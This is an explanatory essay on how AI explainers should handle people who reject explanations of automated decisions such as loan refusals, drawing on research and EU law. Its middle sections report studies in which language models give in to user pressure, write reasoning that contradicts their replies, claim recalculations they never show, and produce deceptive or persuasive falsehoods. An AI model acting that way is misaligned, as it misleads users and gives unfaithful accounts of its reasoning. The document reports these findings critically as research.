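Besides deciding whether to give way, the chatbot has to find and correct anything the applicant has misunderstood in the explanation. Language models may be worse than people at the back-and-forth this requires. In *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), two partners saw a room from different positions and exchanged messages to answer questions about it. Pairs of people got 95% right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 72% when paired with itself. People's messages became more precise over time, but the models kept exploring without reaching a shared understanding of the room. This is weak evidence about explanations, because the models also had trouble with the geometry of the rooms.

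*Explanation Navigator* gives more direct evidence. The system's designers, Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi, began by interviewing nine people who had no training in machine learning. Each looked at a neural network's score for Alex, an imaginary applicant for a higher credit card limit. They saw three explanations in turn:

- Feature importance showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered his score.
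- A counterfactual showed the smallest set of changes that would have got him a better score.
- A set of curves showed how his score would vary if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

The interviewers asked which facts had mattered most, whether a given fact had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change. No single explanation could answer all four questions. People read each explanation correctly but seldom noticed when it couldn't answer a question. All nine tried to judge importance from the curves. One reasoned that the fact with the steepest curve must have affected Alex's result the most, but a curve shows what would happen if the fact changed, not how much it contributed to his score.

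The designers call such explanations leaky. An explanation leaves out how it was made, and people fill the gap with assumptions when they look in it for something it doesn't contain.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. People stuck to the one they found clearest and ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that chose the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read the feature importance explanation and still insisted on using the curves. The explanation was correct, but nobody had told the participant why the curves couldn't answer the question.

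Explanation Navigator can state the limits of the explanation on the screen before it offers a more suitable one. To do this, it stores a description of each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how it works and what nobody can conclude from it, and compares the user's question with the description of the one being shown.

A user looking at the curves might ask which fact mattered most. The system would tell her that each curve comes from varying one fact while holding the others fixed, so the curve can't measure how much that fact contributed to the current score. It would then show feature importance, keeping the curves on the screen so that she could compare the two explanations.

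The designers tested this online with 316 people, who saw either feature importance or the curves. Each type of explanation had three groups. The first got only the explanation and a short note, the second could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no other explanation, and the third had the full system. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. Six of the questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct reply to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

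| Share of the unanswerable questions people recognized | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Pointing out the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped considerably more. People also did better on the questions the explanation could answer, which suggests the chatbot hadn't simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that should have lowered their scores on those questions. With feature importance, for example, 67.6% of answers to these questions were right in the group without a chatbot and 80.4% with the full system.

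Some of the benefit may come from practice, because people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. The online study also had no group whose chatbot gave a second explanation without stating the limits of the first, so the evidence against doing this comes from nine interviews. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

People in the study accepted the explanation as proof of something it didn't show, rather than rejecting it. A system that checks only for objections would miss this. But the same repair also suits many objections. The applicant who replies "So my debts mattered most?" and then disputes it may be disputing a claim the lender never made.

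### Is the second explanation true?

In Explanation Navigator, a language model interprets the question and words the reply, but separate programs produce the explanations by running calculations on the neural network. A second explanation is therefore a new measurement of what the network does, which is an advantage over an ordinary chatbot. It can still mislead, as LIME did when it overlooked the flower measurements.

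When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to explain its answer again, it generates more text. This may be a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer, or just a plausible story that the user hasn't yet rejected. The user can't tell which from the wording. In one of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the right answer until the user disagreed. It then said it was recalculating, but showed no calculation and gave a wrong answer.

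Tang and colleagues looked for such gaps in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. Whenever a model gave in to the user and its reasoning was available, they had another language model check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the false-fact conversations, the correct position was still there in 83% of these cases for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the argument about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but at the twelfth turn it agreed with the user about weight sensors. In its reasoning, it described this as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

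That reply was clearly not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The percentages are less clear evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model can mention the correct position in its reasoning and still find the user's argument stronger. The written reasoning may also be incomplete or misleading. These figures concern replies in which the model changed its answer, whereas the applicant who asks for another explanation usually wants a better account of the same decision. They show that a model's reply can depart from its reasoning under pressure, but they don't measure how often a second explanation of an unchanged answer is less faithful than the first.

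A model may also say it agrees with the user without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models Lee tested, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. An applicant who got such a reply might think the lender had accepted her objection.

A lender's chatbot that offers another explanation should say what is new about it. If it has only restated the 45% figure in simpler terms, it should say so. If it has run the lending model again with lower debts, it can report the result as further evidence of what led to the decision. If it has come up with another argument for the refusal, such as the applicant's short time in her job, it must not present this as the reason she was refused.

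When the chatbot worked out the disputed figure itself, it can show the applicant a calculation to check. The calculation may not match how the chatbot first arrived at 45%, but if it lists a car loan she has already paid off, she can point out the error.

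## Should the explainer switch to an explanation that persuades better?

Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant mainly because of her debts and her short time in her job, and she doesn't believe these could matter so much. The software could instead give her the explanation that she was late paying a credit card bill last year. This is true, and she would accept it at once, but the late payment hardly affected the result.

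Miller's survey offers some support for choosing explanations that persuade better. People judge explanations partly by how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they fit existing beliefs. If the goal is to give the most likely causes of an event, Miller suggests using these qualities to choose among the likely ones. If the goal is to build trust, he would consider these qualities "beside or even above likelihood".

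He draws on experiments about how people choose explanations. In one, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. They preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. That may be good reasoning, since three separate problems at once are usually less likely than one. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which a combination of diseases was sometimes more likely than a single disease. Even when participants knew how common each disease was, they tended to choose the single disease unless the combination was much more likely.

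### What acceptance is worth

The case for persuasion is that people can use only the explanations they accept. A patient who doesn't believe her doctor's explanation of why she needs a drug may stop taking it, even if the explanation is accurate. Every explanation leaves something out, so choosing the true causes that someone will find easiest to believe isn't necessarily dishonest.

But a selection of true causes can mislead. An applicant who hears only about the late payment may set up automatic payments, reapply next year and be refused again because of her debts. The lender can safely leave out a cause only if knowing about it wouldn't change what she does next, including whether she contests the decision, so it should tell her about the debts.

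Switching explanations until one succeeds also makes acceptance nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose applicants accept 60% of true explanations and 30% of false ones. These numbers are invented. If the software gives one explanation, an applicant is twice as likely to accept it if it is true. Now suppose the software has five false explanations and offers them in turn until she accepts one. If her reactions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

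$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Five true explanations would succeed about 99% of the time. Her "I see" is only 1.2 times as likely after true explanations as after false ones, so the lender can learn very little from it. It is also poor evidence that she understood, because the software has been searching for her agreement rather than for gaps in her knowledge.

### Answering people's own reasons

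When someone rejects an explanation, the explainer may only need to answer that person's particular reasons for doubting it, not switch to a different explanation. Good evidence for this comes from people who believe conspiracy theories and so reject the standard account of some event. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced such beliefs, with unusually large effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations.

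Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why. Their two new experiments included 2,193 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model summarized the belief in one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. In the standard version, the model answered the person's reasons with facts and arguments. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

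- They told people that the AI would try to change their minds.
- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the model to inform people rather than persuade them.
- They roughly halved the length of its replies.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person.
- They told the model to persuade without using facts or arguments.

Only the last change substantially weakened the effect. The most useful result for an explainer is that a model told to inform people persuaded them without being told to. An explainer that can give a more specific explanation therefore has much less reason to switch to a more persuasive one.

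No group in the experiments received facts that weren't tailored to their own reasons, so the results don't show how much the tailoring added to the effect of the facts. The same researchers also ran the original study, and an independent team might get smaller effects.

### The same method works for falsehoods

Facts and arguments can also persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory, and was allowed to lie. The experiment found no consistent advantage for the truth. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, although arguing against the theories produced more of the very large changes.

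People also rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. An explainer that chose explanations by how much trust they produced would therefore have favored the false ones. Corrections reversed the added belief, but a loan applicant who has accepted a false explanation has no reason to ask for a correction.

The person receiving the explanation also can't count on seeing through a skilled persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in a comparison that included four world champion debaters.

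### More persuasive and less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing what happens when a system chooses its words by how well they will persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a political statement moved on a 100-point scale, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

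In one experiment, a system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With two open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Accuracy fell further when the researchers told models to use lots of facts and evidence. This was the most persuasive of eight instructions, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, about 30% of them inaccurate, or six to seven false claims. Across all combinations, the average was 5.6 claims,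 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training the two open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate and didn't measurably change how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, an explainer could check its claims and drop the false ones without becoming much less persuasive, though none of the experiments tested this.

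These people were discussing policy questions, few of which have a single correct answer. An explanation of a loan refusal is easier to check, because the lender has the file and the model. The result still suggests that a chatbot told to make the refusal more convincing would add claims, some of them wrong.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Experiments on explanations themselves show the danger more clearly. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The labels were wrong about half the time. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

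*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the sizes of the effects. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected.

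The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. This may be because an honest explanation often agrees with what someone already believes, which leaves less to change, rather than because lies are better arguments. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and GPT-3 is very old by now. There is stronger evidence that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict worked less well on false headlines, so people were paying some attention to the argument.

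A lender should check its decision before it looks for a more convincing explanation, because explaining a mistaken decision more convincingly could make matters worse.

### Refusing an assumption

An applicant may also reject an explanation because of an assumption behind it. If the lender says it turned her down because people from her neighborhood often fail to repay, she can understand the explanation and still have good reason not to accept it.

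Shahvisi (2021), in *Resisting Wrongful Explanations*, defends such refusals on philosophical grounds. In her account, people ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and the explanation works by changing the assumptions that made it surprising, but sometimes they shouldn't change those assumptions. She discusses the writer Patricia Williams, who described how New York shops in the 1980s used door buzzers to keep out customers they thought undesirable, mostly because of race. In the public debate, people urged Black customers to understand the shopkeepers' fear. To accept that explanation, Williams would have had to see herself as threatening because she was Black.

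A generalization can mislead even when it is accurate. If someone asks why women wear makeup more often than men, one answer is that women care more about how they look. Shahvisi accepts that this may be true of our society, but the answer stops too early and suggests that women are like this by nature. If the listener asks why women care more, the explainer eventually has to talk about how society treats women.

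Shahvisi recommends a tactic she calls "disunderstanding", in which the listener pretends not to understand. In her example, from the television show *The Apprentice*, a contestant said her team should choose attractive people to sell burgers in London's financial district, where most workers are men. The businesswoman Karren Brady asked what she meant, and when the contestant hinted at the answer, Brady said she still didn't know. The contestant could explain herself only by stating the sexist assumption aloud, and the group fell silent.

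An applicant could pretend not to understand a lender's explanation by asking, "What does my neighborhood have to do with me?" A planner like PEA's might treat this as ordinary confusion and define "neighborhood". The software can instead state the assumption that her neighbors' repayment records are a good guide to hers, and show the evidence for it, without having to work out whether she is pretending. This answers her question if she was confused, and gives her a definite claim to dispute if she wasn't.

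The lender's next step depends on what is wrong with the assumption. If the evidence doesn't support it, the lender should withdraw the explanation and reconsider the refusal. If it is true but incomplete, the lender should add what is missing. For example, people in the area may have fallen behind on their loans because a factory closed, and that pattern may not apply to a nurse who works across town. If the assumption is true but an unfair basis for a decision, someone with the authority to change the lender's policy should consider her objection.

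### True but unwelcome

Repeatedly questioning an explanation's assumptions works just as well when the assumptions are true. Suppose an applicant has failed to repay two of her last three loans, and the lender says that people with such a record are more likely to fail again. She can ask why her past should matter, then why the lender trusts its statistics, and so on indefinitely. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can likewise respond to every fact by asking why anyone would trust its source.

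Shahvisi recognizes that people with power sometimes feign incomprehension to discredit others. A lender's chatbot would do much the same if it answered every complaint with "I'm sorry, I don't understand." But she doubts that anyone could successfully misuse disunderstanding this way, because she thinks oppressive claims, unlike the arguments against them, depend on unstated, harmful assumptions.

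This seems too optimistic. Every explanation depends on unstated assumptions, and anyone who keeps asking "why?" will eventually reach one that the explainer can't support. PEA reached that point as soon as a user questioned its definition of maintainability. An explainer's failure to answer therefore doesn't prove that it was wrong.

Shahvisi's argument is stronger as a reason to state assumptions than as a way to judge them. Once the lender has stated its assumption about past loans, it can defend it with the records of similar borrowers. The assumption also concerns something the applicant did herself, rather than a group she belongs to. If the evidence is good and her only objection is that she dislikes it, the lender should keep the explanation rather than replace a true reason with one she would rather hear. It can put the point kindly and tell her what would count in her favor, such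 as a year of on-time payments.

### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023) later proposed a different approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He asks readers to imagine two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller argues that most AI systems that support decisions behave like Bluster, because they make a recommendation and then defend it. This includes systems that give contrastive explanations, which his survey had encouraged. These systems explain why the recommended option is better than the others, but not what might be right about the alternatives.

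He calls the alternative evaluative AI. His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the program shows that the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can examine other diagnoses the same way, and makes the final decision.

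With this design, a doctor who disagrees can look up the evidence for and against her own view without having to get the program to change its recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The program measured how strongly each feature of a house supported each price. For a feature $x$ and a price $h$, the weight of evidence is

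$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

If 40% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of other houses are, then a house being old is evidence that its price is low, with a weight of log 2. A negative weight would mean the evidence was against a low price.

One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. By design, the program was wrong about six of the twelve houses.

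| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the program's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose another answer when the program was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence on all three prices made people much less likely to repeat the program's mistakes, and slightly more likely to miss its correct answers. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the program is wrong. If $w$ is the share of wrong predictions, showing all the evidence leads to fewer mistakes of these two kinds than showing a prediction when

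$$w(0.74-0.53) > (1-w)(0.24-0.18),$$

or when the program is wrong more than about 22% of the time. With the unrounded percentages, the figure is 24%. It would be higher still if it allowed for people who rejected a wrong prediction and then chose another wrong price. People might also behave differently with a better program, so this is only a rough guide. It does suggest that the experiment, with a program that was wrong half the time, was a favorable test for evaluative AI.

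Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. One house's real price was high, but all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in a smaller follow-up group who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

### The added effort

Miller raises two objections to his own proposal. People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options takes more mental effort than accepting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Miller thinks the extra effort is worthwhile mainly for fairly important decisions that someone makes infrequently, has time to consider and is accountable for.

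A newer experiment supports the worry about effort. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who got only a recommendation, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9.

All three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working without AI, and the drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those working alone. Benk and Miller regard the lower standard as a hidden bias, since in a criminal investigation it could mean more false accusations. But people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present,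 so in this task a lower standard may have partly corrected for excessive caution.

Evaluative AI would suit a loan officer better than an applicant, because the officer makes the decision. She could compare the evidence for approving the loan, refusing it or offering a smaller one before she has a refusal to defend. The applicant can still benefit from seeing the same evidence. If the lender tells her that her steady income counted for her and her debts and short time in her job counted against her, she can check whether it left out something in her favor, such as her six years of doing the same work for another employer.

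## What should end an exchange in which every explanation is refused?

Suppose a lender's software has told an applicant that her debts are 45% of her income, listed those debts, and shown her what counted for and against the loan. She still asks why it refused her, and she finds something else to ask about in each new explanation. Miller calls this the failure cycle, in which the explainee keeps requesting explanations and the dialogue never ends.

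Douglas Walton dealt with this problem in CE, his three-stage system of rules for explanatory dialogue. In the opening stage, the explainer states something both parties accept as true, such as that it refused the loan, and the explainee asks why. In the explanation stage, the explainer offers an explanation or admits it has none, and the explainee says she understands or asks for more. In the closing stage, the explainer can test her understanding with an examination. One of the rules for closing the examination covers stopping for "practical reasons".

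A lender might count a shortage of time or the cost of keeping staff on the phone as practical reasons. Some rule of this kind is necessary, since no conversation can last forever. But a lender that didn't want to hear objections could cite practical reasons at the first one. Madumal and colleagues criticize Walton's models more broadly, as idealized, unsupported by real conversations, and apparently unable to represent the way people keep returning to the same points.

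### Moves and records

Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, extended CE into a system called ECE, whose rules bring the dialogue to an end without anyone having to call time. It has six moves:

- The explainer states a fact that both parties accept.
- The explainee asks for an explanation of a statement.
- The explainer offers an explanation, made up of one or more statements.
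- The explainer says that it has no explanation.
- The explainee says that she understands.
- The explainee says that she doesn't understand, either one statement or the whole explanation.

Both parties can also go back to an earlier point in the dialogue, which CE doesn't allow.

ECE keeps two records. The commitment store lists everything the explainer has stated or used in an explanation, and helps keep its explanations consistent. A lender that has said its limit is 40% can't later explain the same refusal by citing a limit of 50%. The other lists what the explainee does not yet understand. A statement goes on this list when she asks for an explanation of it and comes off when she says she understands. The dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end.

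A dialogue about the loan might run as follows.

| Step | Move | What she does not yet understand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lender states that it refused the loan | Nothing listed |
| 2 | She asks why | The refusal |
| 3 | The lender says that her debts are 45% of her income and that its limit is 40% | The refusal |
| 4 | She says she doesn't understand the 45% and asks about it | The refusal, the 45% |
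| 5 | The lender lists her credit cards, car loan and student loan | The refusal, the 45% |
| 6 | She says she understands the 45% | The refusal |
| 7 | She says the explanation as a whole makes no sense to her | The refusal |
| 8 | The lender goes back to step 2 and says that the new payments would leave her $100 a month to live on | The refusal |
| 9 | She says she understands | Nothing listed |

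The list also prevents circular explanations, because the explainer may not use a statement that is still on the list to explain another. Suppose the applicant asks why her debts have grown, and the lender says she has paid a lot of late fees. If she asks why she has paid so many, the lender can't answer that her debts have grown, because she is still waiting to understand that.

This ban is sometimes too strict. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) points out that a circular argument proves nothing if its conclusion is its only support, but that a circular explanation can be correct. In its example, a diabetic who gains weight produces more insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight. Debts and late fees can also increase each other, and this may be the most useful thing the lender could tell the applicant. Under ECE's rules, the lender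 would have to describe the whole loop in one explanation, because the rules wouldn't let it complete the loop over several answers.

### Why the dialogue has to end

Arioua and Croitoru prove that an ECE dialogue ends if the explainer knows finitely many explanations, each with finitely many statements. The proof treats the dialogue as a tree in which each move branches off from the move it answers.

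The width of the tree is limited. Nobody may give the same reply to the same move twice, so the applicant's question at step 2 can lead to only as many answers as the lender has explanations, and each answer contains a limited number of statements for her to ask about. The depth is limited too, because the lender knows a limited number of statements and can't go back to one that she is still waiting to understand. She also can't withdraw "I understand" and start again on the same explanation.

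A finite dialogue can still be very long. If every statement has two explanations of two statements each, one question can lead to four more, and those four to sixteen. Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that the number of steps can grow exponentially, and describe this as a drawback of letting the explainee ask about parts of an explanation.

The rule against withdrawing "I understand" is also a problem because people can sincerely believe they understand something until they have to use it, as the students who rated their knowledge of zippers discovered. An applicant might say she understands the 45%, then try to work it out herself and fail. Arioua and Croitoru recognize that someone with an illusion of understanding should get a second chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

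The explainer can't reply directly when the explainee says "I don't understand any of it." It could explain a particular statement if she named one, but when she rejects the whole explanation, as at step 7, it can only return to her original question with a different explanation. Once it has none left, the rules, read literally, don't even let it say so, because "I have no explanation" is available only if it never had one. The dialogue would then stop, with the refusal still on the list of things she doesn't understand.

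ECE also lets the explainee ask for an explanation only if she has none of her own, and Bex and Walton have a similar rule. This prevents pointless questions, but people who refuse an explanation often have a rival one. An applicant who suspects that the lender turned her down because of her neighborhood already has an explanation, so under these rules she couldn't ask for the lender's.

### When she disputes a claim

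At step 3, the applicant might understand the 45% but think it is wrong. ECE lets the parties switch to an argument after any attempted explanation. The explainer then defends a statement from the explanation, and the explainee can demand reasons, present counterarguments or concede. In Arioua and Croitoru's example about why coal is black, the explainee may doubt that the Earth is more than a million years old. He asks for a justification and concedes after the explainer gives two arguments.

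The explainer can also withdraw a claim during the argument, which the explanation rules don't provide for. A lender that finds an error in its 45% figure can retract the figure, and the retraction still holds when the parties return to the explanation.

But ECE records the result of the argument badly. The disputed statement comes off the list of things the explainee doesn't understand if the explainer wins, and stays on if the explainer loses. An applicant who proves that her debts are 20% would therefore be listed as not understanding why they are 45%. If the lender used this list to decide what to explain next, it would explain the false figure again.

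The proof that the dialogue ends doesn't cover these arguments either. Arioua and Croitoru leave that case to future work, so their proof doesn't apply when the two sides disagree, which may be when it is needed most. The proof for DR-Arg, the framework in which an applicant argued about her father's guarantee, does cover disagreement. But it relies on both sides eventually saying that they understand, and a real applicant may refuse to say so.

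### An ending is not a success

ECE's proof shows that the dialogue will stop, but the explainee could still be as confused as she was at the start. Luo and colleagues' theorem is more encouraging because it guarantees success if the explainer knows an explanation that the explainee can understand.

The explainer starts with every explanation available to it. After each failure, it discards those that depend on a statement or step the listener has marked as one they can't justify. It then considers both explaining the part that failed and explaining the original claim another way. It chooses the option with the fewest parts that might give the listener trouble, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps. This keeps it from endlessly explaining smaller and smaller details.

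In this model, the applicant's feedback is always truthful, so if one of the explanations would work for her, the explainer never discards it. The number of other explanations is finite, so the explainer can reach the right one. An applicant who falsely said she couldn't follow a step, to annoy the lender, could make the explainer discard the explanation that would have worked.

If the explainer knows no suitable explanation, the conversation ends when it runs out of explanations to try. Luo and colleagues mention this outcome but don't say what should happen next. The explainer also can't tell in advance that this will happen, because it only finds out when its last explanation fails. The theorem covers only whether the listener understands an explanation, not whether they accept it.

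Two other systems define the end of a dialogue without requiring the explainee to agree. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) describes one, in which a user questions a computer's plan. The dialogue always ends, and one possible result is that the plan is invalid and its explanation unacceptable. But an explanation counts as acceptable once the planner has answered all the user's questions and she has no more to ask, even if she still disagrees.

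Bex and Walton's dialogue can end in two ways. The explainee may accept the explanation. If she isn't satisfied, the two sides examine the explanation until they establish whether it holds up. The second ending suits a stubborn disagreement much better, because the examination can reach a result that one side dislikes. But if the lender's software both conducts the examination and decides its result, it will be judging its own explanation.

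### Stopping before the explanations run out

These proofs depend on a limited supply of explanations, but a language model can reword "your debts are 45% of your income" indefinitely. A program that compared only the wording would count each version as a new explanation. A lender's chatbot should therefore treat a message as a repetition if it contains no fact or inference that the applicant hasn't already heard.

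A chatbot has run out of explanations once it has given every reason that actually contributed to its refusal, even if it could write more that sound plausible.

It may be sensible to stop even earlier, because each failure makes it less likely that the next explanation will work. Suppose the lender thinks it equally likely that the applicant needs a better explanation and that she rejects the decision itself. If she needs a better explanation, each attempt has a 50% chance of working. If she rejects the decision, no explanation will work. These numbers are invented. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next attempt works is

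$$0.5 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5^n}{0.5 \times 0.5^n + 0.5} = \frac{0.5}{1+2^n}.$$

The first attempt has a 25% chance of working, the second 17%, the third 10% and the fourth less than 6%. By then the lender has good reason to believe she is disputing the decision. It could have found this out much sooner by asking her what she thought was wrong.

The right moment to stop explaining also depends on the stakes. If someone refuses every explanation of a film recommendation, the software can suggest another film or stop. If the lender's software stops explaining, the applicant still has no loan, and she may be right that she should have one.

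### Handing the decision to a person

For a decision like this, the exchange should lead to a review by someone who can change the decision. A call center worker who can only repeat the 45% figure would just be explaining the decision again. The reviewer needs the authority to approve the loan and access to the evidence, including bank statements the software never received.

The reviewer also needs a record of the conversation, so that the applicant doesn't have to start again. It should include the reasons the lender gave, the claims she disputed, her evidence and anything the lender has already corrected. ECE's list would be a poor substitute, because it would show only that she didn't understand the refusal.

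In the European Union, people have a legal right to such a review in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if the law authorizes it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

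She can use these rights without understanding or accepting an explanation. A chatbot that made her go through four explanations before it mentioned the review would make these rights harder to use. It should offer the review with the first explanation, and she can still ask questions.

The word "solely" limits the right. If a loan officer uses a score as one piece of evidence and really makes the decision herself, Article 22 may not apply. When someone uses the right to contest a decision, the company has to reconsider it but can reach the same result.

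### A good score and a refused contract

An Austrian case shows what can happen when someone doesn't accept the explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score didn't explain the refusal.

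CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), she wanted to understand the logic behind the assessment and, if necessary, correct the calculation. Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets, according to Inventa. A court in Vienna then referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025.

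The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) mainly concerns Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help.

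According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person assessed to "understand and challenge the automated decision". That is a better test of a sufficient explanation than the person's agreement. Suppose a lender tells an applicant which debts it counted, where the figures came from and what limit it applied. She may still refuse to accept the decision, but she can check those details and contest it. If the lender says only that her credit standing is insufficient, it hasn't met this standard, however often it repeats itself.

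The ruling also deals with an explainer that won't show its reasoning. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that business secrecy doesn't prevent a company from giving the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The authority or court can compare Dun & Bradstreet's account with its actual calculation. CK could not have learned from further explanations whether the two matched, because the company would have written those explanations too.

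The court did not decide that CK should get the phone contract. Her case also shows that a review can involve two companies, because the scoring company can correct a score but the operator decides whether to offer a contract. If a lender's software relies on an outside score, the applicant needs a reviewer at the lender and a way to dispute the score with the company that produced it.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

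Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

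Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. But it gives her only an explanation. If she rejects that too, she has to look elsewhere for a right to a review.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 86 is not one of those rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that nobody can use it until the classification rules apply.

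### Whether the review changes anything

Article 22 doesn't require companies to publish how many people contest a decision or how many succeed, so outsiders can't easily tell how often these reviews change the outcome. Even a published rate would be easy to misread, because it would cover only the people who ask for a review.

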